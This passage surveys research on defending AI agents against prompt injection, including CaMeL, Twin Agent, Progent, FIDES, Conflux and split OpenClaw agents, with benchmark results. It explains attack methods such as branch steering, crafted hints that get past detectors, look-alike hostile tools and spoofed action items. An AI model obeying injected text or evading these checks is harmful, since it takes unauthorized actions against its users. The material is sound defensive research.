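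Foerster and colleagues tested how much a planner can accomplish by preparing branches for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent normally looks at the screen again before each action. In their version, the planner writes a complete plan before the agent acts, and a reader that can interpret images answers questions such as whether a login page is open.

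The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the design kept up to 57% of the undefended agent's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, it kept 28%. Someone using the agent on a real account would need a way to choose the best plan before running it, because a failed attempt might already have sent or deleted something.

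Each branch also gives an attacker another path to exploit. A web page can mislead the reader so that the program takes a branch the planner wrote for a different situation, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it. CaMeL's labels are hard to apply here because a click at the same point on the screen might close a notice or confirm a payment. The researchers tried comparing the reader's answer with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the answer, but attacks got past both.

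One advantage of a complete plan is that software or a person can inspect it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in their system, CaMeLoT, to check rules that cover a whole task. In one of their examples, a security team requires approval before an agent isolates a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step, possibly after a lot of work. CaMeLoT examines the possible paths through the program before it runs and sends any path that breaks the rule back to the planner, so that the planner can write a better plan. To keep this check manageable, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

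Another approach lets the planner receive a little information from the reader. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extend Willison's exception for fixed categories. Their reader may return numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. They reason that an attacker can't express a new instruction in these forms.

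The design was tested on three agents. The first, a shopping agent, judges products partly by their reviews, which strangers write. The reader scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is, and the planner receives the median scores. In the second, a calendar agent, the planner receives proposed meeting times from a fixed set of slots. In the third, a bug-fixing agent, the planner can't read the bug report, but it receives a category for the fault and the numbers of the files and lines that look suspicious.

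| Agent | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without the defence | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost nothing, because a few numbers or times contain most of what they need from a stranger. A bug report often explains in ordinary language what went wrong, and much of that explanation is lost when the reader reduces it to categories and line numbers. Jacob and colleagues also had to find suitable fields for each task, and those for bug fixing took considerable testing. Their defence doesn't stop false information, so a hostile report could still direct the agent to the wrong file.

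### The case for limited agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that such losses are hard to avoid. Better models and detectors may stop more attacks, but they will probably remain heuristic, working often but without a guarantee. A general-purpose agent has powerful tools, reads strangers' text and may have to do almost anything. The researchers think such an agent is unlikely to be reliably safe while it and its defences depend on the current kind of language model. They therefore recommend building agents for particular applications and preventing them from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

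"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger a harmful action. The principle also covers the agent's answers, which can leak data. The paper describes six designs that follow it to different degrees.

| Design | How it limits the agent | What an attacker's text can still affect |
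|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted. | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | How the agent treats that document |
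| Dual LLM | A planner holds the tools and a reader handles untrusted text. | The values that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL. | The values in the program, unless labels and rules restrict their use |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its final answer. | Any step that used the request before its removal |

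How much these limits reduce an assistant's usefulness depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the two-model design to reduce it little for an email and calendar assistant, because a stranger's email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. The reading model could still hide private data in a draft reply, for instance in invisible characters, and even a careful user might approve it without noticing.

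A fixed list of tool calls can be too weak a defense for an assistant that finds and sorts files. Searching for files and moving them are harmless in themselves, but an attacker who influences the details of those calls could have the assistant find sensitive files and put them on a public drive. The researchers prefer that a separate model examine each file and return only a yes or no, or a category from a set list. A hostile file can then end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect what happens to the others.

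A coding assistant loses more in the safest version the paper describes, because the planner gets no explanations or examples from outside documentation. The reader converts the documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with strict limits such as a maximum of 30 characters for a name. Willison (2025), in a commentary on the paper also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that even this is safe, because a 30-character function name could be enough to suggest a harmful command.

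CaMeL accepts any request that its tools can handle, but for each request it can run only the steps that the planner wrote in advance, so it isn't a counterexample to the argument. A stronger objection is that not everyone needs a guarantee. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on the AgentDojo banking tasks. A company might reasonably accept a small risk in return for an agent that completes twice as many tasks, at least if it can repair the worst outcome.

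### Twin Agent's short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) makes a trade of this kind. The Explore Agent is the reader, and the Safe Agent is the model with the tools. The Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent short hints in ordinary language, of up to 100 or 200 characters depending on the task.

The hints can be short because the Explore Agent also receives a record of what the Safe Agent has done so far. It only has to supply what the Safe Agent needs for its next step, rather than summarise a whole bug report. The Safe Agent can read the code and run commands, and it chooses each action after seeing the results of the last one, which restores much of the flexibility that a fixed plan removes.

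Hu and colleagues have observed that attackers can still take over the strongest current models, but usually need long texts to do so. The design's security depends on this remaining true, so the system cuts or blocks hints that exceed a length limit. A second model checks each hint for signs of an injection, and the Safe Agent's instructions are to treat hints as information rather than commands.

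Limiting the length of hints would offer little protection by itself. The eight bytes of a CAN message were enough to turn a car's steering wheel because the receiving unit treated them as a command. Twin Agent is safe only if the Safe Agent reliably avoids treating hints as commands.

The researchers compared Twin Agent with undefended agents and stricter designs. For bug fixing, they added attacks to real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a widely used set of programming problems. They also ran tests on AgentDojo and on some customer-management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark.

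| Tasks and model | Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models, with no communication from the reader to the planner | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
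| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

Twin Agent completed about as many tasks as the undefended agents, and far fewer attacks succeeded. However, some of the comparisons favor it. The strict two-model agent fixed no bugs because it received nothing from the bug reports. The earlier design by Jacob and colleagues is a fairer comparison. It passed on categories and line numbers, and fixed 45% of a slightly different selection of the same bugs with the same model. To save computing costs, Hu and colleagues also gave CaMeL three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten. With ten, it completes about 35% of the AgentDojo tasks, still well below Twin Agent's result.

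The AgentDojo average also hides a large loss on tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat program. Twin Agent completed 66.7% of them, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent. Gains in the other three groups made up for this.

All the attacks in the table were fixed texts that the researchers had not adapted to Twin Agent. They then ran a stronger test on the bug-fixing agent, in which an automated attacker wrote hints designed to get past the detector and persuade the Safe Agent. A second text in the bug report told the Explore Agent to pass these hints on, and in a separate test it did so every time. In full runs, hostile hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

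When the researchers repeated those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks succeeded. They conclude that the failures were partly due to chance, but they still count any successful attack as a security failure. An attacker can file many bug reports against a public software project, so an attack that usually fails could eventually work. The researchers suggest using a better detector, or running the agent several times and taking a vote. Twin Agent already costs about twice as much per bug as the undefended agent, and repeated runs would add to that.

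Developers can also adjust the limit on hint length. In tests with limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the Safe Agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed. The best limit may therefore change with each new model and attack method.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it. In Willison's design and in CaMeL, the attacker's text never reaches the planner, so an injection can't add a tool call even if the planner would obey any instruction it received. In Twin Agent, up to 200 characters of that text can reach the model with the tools, so the design again relies partly on that model's training to stop attacks.

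## Checking each tool call against permissions and data labels

Ordinary software can check each tool call before it runs, and the software's rules still apply after an attacker has taken over the model. Under capability gating, a call runs only if rules outside the model permit the tool, its arguments and the origin of the data. CaMeL applies such rules to a program that its planner writes in advance. Progent and FIDES apply them to agents that choose one step at a time. Progent checks the tool and its arguments, and FIDES checks where the data came from.

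### Progent's rules for one task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in a particular email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's own Slack account. By the time the agent has read those messages, its policy consists of four rules:

- The agent may search for emails with the sender and subject that the user named.
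- It may look up the user's Slack details.
- It may read the 20 most recent emails.
- It may send Slack messages with any text, but only to the user.

Progent blocks every call that no rule allows. In the example, an injection in one of the 20 emails causes the agent to try to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

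Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defence that removes the tools a task doesn't seem to need. Like the Leaf's gateway, this defence doesn't check the contents of what it lets through. It sometimes removed a tool the task needed, and any tool it left in place was open to misuse.

A language model writes the policy, because nobody could write a policy like this by hand for every request. It writes the first version from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. In the example, that version allowed only the search for the email, because the model couldn't tell from the request what else the task would involve. As results come in, the model proposes new versions.

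These updates are risky because the model that writes the policy now reads untrusted text too. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another. The solver checks that the new policy allows no tool call that the old one didn't. If so, the update takes effect automatically; otherwise, it needs approval. For example, once the model has learned the user's Slack account name, it can restrict messages to that account on its own, but it needs approval to give the agent another tool.

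The solver can't determine whether a request for more tools is legitimate. The to-do email gave the agent a good reason to request three more, and a hostile email could prompt it to request a fourth in the same way. A person or a fixed rule has to decide which requests to allow.

### Progent's benchmark results

In Shi and colleagues' main tests, GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. Without Progent, 39.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent. With Progent, the rates fell to 1.0% and 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These figures are for a careless user who approves every policy expansion.

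On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. Approving every update was safer than never updating, presumably because most updates tightened the policy. Only 6% expanded it. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. However, the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would, for instance, never allow payments to just any recipient, so less careful users would probably do worse.

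Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. Rules they wrote by hand with that knowledge stopped all the attacks.

Progent can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls. An attacker who persuades an AI travel agent to prefer one hotel over another doesn't need a forbidden tool. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their tests. In the Slack example, a hostile email could still put false statements in the summary, because the rule allows any text.

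### How labels combine

FIDES, presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label records whether an untrusted person could have influenced the data, and the confidentiality label records who may read it.

Labels have an order, from less to more restrictive. For integrity, trusted (T) comes below untrusted (U), written T ⊑ U. A value derived from several sources takes the join of their labels, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them:

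ℓ(derived value) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

With only two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), T ⊔ T = T, and any join that includes a U gives U. A summary of nine trusted documents and one untrusted document is therefore labeled U.

For confidentiality, a label is the set of permitted readers, and the join of labels is their intersection. Suppose the user and the supplier may read the supplier's offer, and the user and the finance department may read the budget. A reply that draws on both has the label {user, supplier} ∩ {user, finance} = {user}. The assistant may show the reply to the user but may not send it to the supplier.

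Before a tool call runs, FIDES compares these labels with a policy. The strictest integrity rule permits an action only if

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n) = T

Here ℓ(call) is the label of the context in which the model chose the action. The corresponding confidentiality rule permits a message only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people who may read the contents.

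The strict integrity rule would stop an assistant from forwarding any text written by a stranger, because the message body would be untrusted. A policy can instead require the call and the recipient to be trusted but allow an untrusted body.

### One email, refused and allowed

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the supplier's latest message and send the summary to Dana, a colleague. The policy requires both the call and the recipient to be trusted.

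| Step | The planner reads the message | The message stays in a variable |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request. | The context is T. | The context is T. |
| The assistant fetches the message, which is U. | The message joins the context, which becomes T ⊔ U = U. | The planner receives only a variable name, so the context stays T. |
| A model writes the summary. | The planner writes it, and it is U. | A reader without tools writes it into a second variable, and it is U. |
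| The planner calls the send tool with Dana's address. | The call and the address are U. FIDES refuses. | The call and the address are T, and only the body is U. FIDES allows it. |

FIDES blocks the first version even if the supplier's message is harmless, because the message could have influenced the planner's choice of tool and recipient. In the second version, a hostile message can change the summary but not who receives it.

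Dana is not a permitted reader of the message, so the confidentiality rule alone would block both versions. The email policy that Costa and colleagues tested exempts calls chosen in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user meant to share the information.

### Why labels spread

Anything in a model's context may have influenced its output, and the basic method can't identify which parts did. It therefore labels every output with the join of all the labels in the context. Once an untrusted email enters the context, every later action in the conversation counts as untrusted. Adding more data can't reverse this, because a join is never less restrictive than the labels it combines.

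Costa and colleagues measured how much label checks reduce an agent's performance on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared an ordinary agent with added label checks to FIDES, which moves data into a variable only if the data would make the context's label more restrictive.

| Tasks completed without attacks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
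| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The travel tasks are an exception because the policies let many of their tools run in an untrusted context, as long as no confidential data leaked. The ordinary agent therefore lost no tasks to the checks, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES. Averaged over all four groups, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables.

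Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded against any design with checks. However, the researchers had labelled every field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. A developer labelling a company's real data doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The result therefore shows that the rule works when the labels are right, but not how often developers would get them right.

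### Lifting a label on purpose

Hiding untrusted data from the planner is enough when the user's request determines the steps, but sometimes the right steps depend on what the agent reads. When a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting, the planner needs some information from the emails to decide whether to create the event. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks as tasks of this kind.

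Declassification means deliberately removing a label that would otherwise block a use of the data. Strictly, the term applies to secrecy labels, and the equivalent for trust labels is endorsement. Both are exceptions to the join rule, so the system is safe only if each exception is justified.

FIDES can allow an action that depends on an untrusted answer if the answer is too short to carry an instruction. For example, the planner uses the reader to check whether any of the emails contains a meeting request, and software restricts the answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records its type, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no for an action that it would block if the action depended on untrusted text. If the answer is yes, the reader puts the time and participants in a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading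 it.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from a list of n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice from eight options carries at most three. Jacob and colleagues restricted their reader's answers for the same reason. FIDES includes the restriction in the label, so a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer for a calendar entry but not for a payment.

The limit applies to each answer separately. If the planner asks 20 yes-or-no questions about the same email, the sender can choose among more than a million combinations of answers. The sender still can't write an instruction but can strongly influence which steps the planner takes. Costa and colleagues did not enforce these limits in their benchmark tests, so their figures don't show how well short answers work in practice.

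### What an allowed answer can still do

Even a yes-or-no answer from the reader can cause harm. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to look up a Paris hotel and book it if its rating is above 4, and the reader reports whether it is. If the policy accepts that answer, someone who can plant a false review or an injection on the hotel's page may be able to change the answer from no to yes, making the agent book the hotel with the user's money.

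Longer answers give an attacker more choice. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email could make the reader return an empty summary. Their policies also allowed some of the benchmark's attacks, such as adding a calendar event with no other participants, or posting a Slack message that contained no links and only information its recipients were allowed to see. The researchers don't count these as successful injections because they broke no rule, although a user might count a false calendar appointment as one.

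The email policy in these tests had a more serious gap, because it checked the label of the call but not those of its arguments. In the earlier example of Bob's document, an attacker changes Bob's address in the meeting notes. FIDES would correctly label that address as untrusted, but this policy would apparently still allow the agent to send the document, because the agent had chosen the call in a trusted context. The policy in the Dana example would block the call because it also requires a trusted recipient.

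The labels in FIDES, like those in CaMeL, can miss secrets that the agent reveals through its choice of steps. Preventing this completely would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

Labels also don't show whether a decision is sensible. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious, and changed the password without reading the untrusted transaction descriptions. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision, even though the agent had ignored most of the evidence.

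### An adaptive test of Progent

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke all relied on a model to resist or detect an attack. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues asked whether defences outside the model would fail in the same way. They compared seven such defences on paper, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, and found that the evidence for them came mostly from fixed sets of attacks. They then tested one of them, Progent.

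A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both the agent and the policy writer. The researchers took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups, combined them with all of that group's attacks, and ran everything three times. In their adaptive attack, they tried to make the policy-writing model permit the harmful call.

| Successful attacks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
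|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording meant to reassure the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the small model ignored the injections even without a defence. The comparison therefore depends on 16 user tasks and a single handwritten attack template, not on automated searches like those of Nasr and colleagues. Shi and colleagues had tried one automated attack on Progent, which raised the attack's success rate only slightly.

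Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this kind, write that the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't establish it. They have not yet tried an attack that uses only permitted actions.

With attacks present, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

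The researchers don't say how many of the remaining failures came from Progent's mechanism and how many from its policies. But unless the checking software has a bug, a harmful call can run only if the current policy allows it, so the successful attacks in the table were probably due to policies that were too permissive, either from the start or after an update. Shi and colleagues' results support this, because the same mechanism stopped every attack on AgentDojo when a careful person reviewed the policies. Policies that were too strict may also explain some of the lost tasks. The agent lost few tasks with GPT-4o's policies in the original tests, although it was also a stronger model there.

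Other failures would come from the mechanism, no matter how good the policy is. Progent checks the value of an argument but not its origin. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, and a rule about argument values can't show whether an attacker changed it. Narisetty and colleagues would like to add a check on origin to systems like Progent, but they consider it an open problem. A program that receives only tool calls and results can't observe which text led the model to choose an argument.

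### Conflux and the people behind an action

A label with two values is too crude for many offices. A colleague's report may be a good enough reason to update a customer record but not to pay an invoice. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, published in November, replace the trust label with the set of people whose information influenced the action. FIDES's mathematics also permits sets of authors, but its tests used only trusted and untrusted. Conflux then looks up each person's permissions in the organisation's existing access-control system:

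Allowed(X) = the actions that every person in X may perform

Suppose Ava asks an agent to create a calendar event. If only Ava has influenced the agent, her permission is enough. If the agent has also read a document by an outsider who isn't allowed to create events in that calendar, Conflux blocks the call without having to determine whether the document contains an injection. If Ava instead asks the agent to update a customer record from a report by her colleague Ben, the update goes ahead as long as both she and Ben are allowed to update the record.

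This resembles the rule Willison and Bista discussed, which would have kept the email assistant from replying to the supplier. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt handle messages separately, with rules about who may see the information and who has consented. Their proof that no action exceeds anyone's permissions doesn't cover sending messages, which is the email assistant's most important action.

Reading another person's text can only reduce the set of allowed actions, so the order of steps matters. An agent can create Ava's event before opening the outsider's document, or open the document in a separate branch that doesn't influence the event. Neither option works if the event depends on the document's contents.

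The researchers tested three ways of deciding whose permissions count, using 351 artificial cases in which agents pass work to one another. The agents could complete the task safely in 208 of them, and 48 were open to attack if the system checked only the requester's permission.

| Whose permissions count | Average number of people | Safe tasks completed | Vulnerable cases left open |
|---|---|---|---|
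| Only the person who made the request | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who verifiably contributed | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Checking only the requester's permissions leaves the agent open to confused deputy attacks. Counting every possible author prevents them but blocks 35 safe tasks. The third rule does well at both stopping attacks and allowing safe tasks, but it needs accurate records of who wrote what. If Ava copies an outsider's text into a new document and the system records only her as the author, the outsider's lack of permission no longer affects the check. An intermediary who decides which messages reach the agent also influences it without writing anything.

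This measurement didn't use a language model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also ran AgentDojo, but only on tasks in which the agent reads data and changes nothing, so those runs can't show whether Conflux stops harmful actions by a real agent or how many useful actions it would block.

### Who writes the policies

A model writes Progent's policies, and their quality depends on which model is used. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was below 5% with every policy-writing model that Shi and colleagues tried, and 1% with the best one. An organisation can add permanent rules that the model's policies can't override, such as a ban on sending certain data outside the company.

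For FIDES, Costa and colleagues wrote three general policies and assigned one to each of 27 tools. Sending money or deleting a file requires a trusted context. Adding people to a calendar event requires both a trusted context and permission for the new participants to see the information. Someone also has to label the data. The researchers treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although people may have shared the email more widely.

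Conflux needs no new policy language because it relies on permissions that administrators have already set. Any mistakes in those permissions therefore affect Conflux too. If the access-control system lets too many people change a record, Conflux will also let an agent influenced by those people change it.

Progent blocks any call that no rule mentions, so a user's task can fail because someone forgot a rule. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it, which creates a security hole. Both systems are vulnerable when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, because they treat the request as trusted.

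*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing Progent policies by hand as error-prone, and warns that hostile tool results may cause the automatic updates to loosen the rules. The solver turns such a change into a request for approval, which helps only if someone is willing to refuse. Other defences have similar difficulties. Of the 41 that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 15 rely on a model to work out what the user intended and 9 rely on people.

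Models write good policies when the request names the files, people and actions involved. They have much less information when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says. The new permissions then have to come from the email, and someone has to decide whether to grant them.

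## A measured test of splitting an OpenClaw agent in two

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. The programmer Peter Steinberger first published it under another name in November 2025. OpenClaw sends each request to an outside model, such as Claude or GPT, and carries out the tool calls that come back. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) split an OpenClaw agent into two agents with different tools and measured how many prompt injections still worked.

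OpenClaw is a hard case because its owner can connect it to almost anything, including email accounts, calendars and private files. Trend Micro, the security company that employs Cheng and Tsao, writes that users can grant it arbitrary permissions without any enforced security checks, and considers it unsuitable for casual use. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the owner has to turn on its sandbox, and otherwise commands normally run directly on the host computer. OpenClaw's developers can't list its privileged actions in advance, as someone building an assistant for one company could, because every installation has different ones.

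Cheng and Tsao tested only a small part of this. Their agents handled email, and the only privileged action was sending a message.

### The reader and the actor

The first agent, the reader, receives the raw emails. Its only tool stores a summary. The second agent, the actor, can fetch that summary, send email and store a result, but never receives the raw emails. The OpenClaw platform enforces these tool lists, so an attacker who takes over the reader can't make it send anything.

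The summary is in JSON, a text format with named fields, which here are the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. Cheng and Tsao expected rewriting an email in this form to remove the persuasive wording that makes an injection work.

A small program checks each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases. In normal use it would reject or clean a suspicious summary. During the tests it only recorded what it found and let every summary through, so the researchers could measure how much of the attackers' text reached the actor.

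This is less strict than Willison's two-model design because, as in Twin Agent, the agent with the send tool reads sentences that a stranger may have influenced.

### 649 attacks from an earlier contest

The attacks came from a public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. They made 461,640 attempts against two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They knew which defences the organisers were using and got feedback on every attempt.

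Cheng and Tsao began with 41,173 attempts from the contest's first phase, which they loosely call successes. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that about 41,000 first-phase attempts triggered the email tool at all, but a detector caught most of these, and only about 3,000 also evaded detection and sent the right content to the right address. Cheng and Tsao apparently used the larger group, which is reasonable for a test without detectors.

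After removing duplicates, Cheng and Tsao ran 22,899 attacks against a single OpenClaw agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Only 649 (2.83%) succeeded, which they credit to the newer model's training. But training can't be the whole explanation, because 47% of attacks succeeded when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on GPT-5 mini in their own email assistant. The two teams used different agent software and may have selected different attacks.

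### Isolation, structured output and both

Cheng and Tsao then ran the 649 attacks against three defended versions. One kept a single agent but made it write its summary in JSON. Another split the agent in two without requiring JSON. The full version split the agent and required JSON.

| What the user asked for | Attacks that worked on the single agent | JSON only | Isolation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
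| A summary of two emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| A summary of ten emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| An answer based on retrieved emails | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, where the attacker wanted a figure from another email | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 (0%) |

JSON alone was a weak defence because the agent that read the hostile email still had the send tool. Isolation helped much more. Cheng and Tsao divide the baseline's 100% by 0.31% to get a 323-fold improvement.

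However, the baseline is 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had succeeded in one run against the undefended agent. A model can respond differently to the same text on a second run, as the Twin Agent tests showed, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed if repeated against that agent. They don't report a second run of their baseline.

The paper's other results give a rough lower estimate of isolation's effect. The version with JSON alone let through 92 attacks, and the undefended agent would presumably have let through about as many. Isolation let through 2, so it probably reduced successful attacks at least 46-fold, without requiring a new model.

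The fall from 2 to 0 is much weaker evidence. If each attack had an independent 0.46% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance of no successes in 649 attempts. The success rate with isolation alone was 0.31%, which is below 0.46%, so the experiment can't show that JSON added any protection once the agents were separate.

### Injected content in 63.7% of summaries

In the full version, the checking program found injected content in 63.7% of the reader's summaries. Its rules are crude and could flag a harmless email address or miss an instruction in ordinary words. Even as a rough count, though, the figure means that attackers' content regularly reached the actor, which could send email but didn't send any in response.

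Cheng and Tsao attribute this to lost context. An instruction that arrives as a line in a summary no longer has the story or the urgency the attacker built around it. This is plausible, but another explanation is possible. In all four scenarios the user wanted a summary or an answer, so the actor never had a good reason to send an email, and an actor that ignored every suggestion in the summary would have scored perfectly.

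Suppose the supplier writes that Thursday's delivery will come to the side entrance and asks the user to let the caretaker know. The reader adds the action item "Tell the caretaker to expect Thursday's delivery at the side entrance." If the user asked only for a summary, the actor displays the item and stops. If the user asked the assistant to deal with the supplier's message, the actor should write to the caretaker, because the list of action items is meant to be acted on.

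Now suppose a stranger wrote the email in the supplier's name. The action item would be identical, and the caretaker would wait at the wrong door. The checking program would find no address, tool call or suspicious phrase. The JSON format wouldn't help either, because it requires the field to contain text but doesn't restrict the text's meaning.

The field is a permitted path, and its danger depends on what the user lets the actor do with it. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that the defence would weaken if attackers could get the actor to follow instructions placed in fields. But they also describe the protection as independent of how the model behaves. That is true of the reader, which has no send tool, but the actor has one, and whether it misuses that tool depends on the model, the task and any further checks on its calls.

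With the restricted answers that Jacob and colleagues use, the reader could report the entrance only as "front" or "side". The answer could still be false, and the designer would have to anticipate that a supplier might write about entrances.

### What the experiment didn't test

None of the attacks was written for the split agent. The contest's participants adapted to its detectors and other defences, but they were attacking a single model that both read the email and could use the tool. Someone attacking the split agent would try to write a request that survives being summarised and looks like a normal part of the job. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't test such attacks. Hu and colleagues did, on Twin Agent, and a few succeeded.

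Cheng and Tsao also didn't test the split agent on the other 22,250 attacks. They still report an attack success rate of 0.009% for isolation over the whole collection, which assumes that every attack that failed against one agent would also fail against two. Most probably would, but an email that did nothing to the original agent might produce a convincing action item in the split one.

The experiment used one model and four closely related email tasks. Cheng and Tsao didn't measure the quality of the summaries and answers, so their results can't show how much useful work is lost by splitting the agent.

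### Other tests of isolation

A separate experiment suggests that isolation can work without a large loss in task completion. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call to a temporary worker agent, which reads the tool's output and returns only values that fit a format set by the main agent. With this isolation alone, 2.19% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. Further checks reduced this to 0.78%. When there was no attack, the complete system finished 64.36% of tasks, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent.

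Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why isolation helps. An ordinary agent keeps everything it has read, so an injection can influence it at each later step. Discarding the worker's context prevents this. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time if the injection arrived with the first result, but only 15.38% if it arrived with the second.

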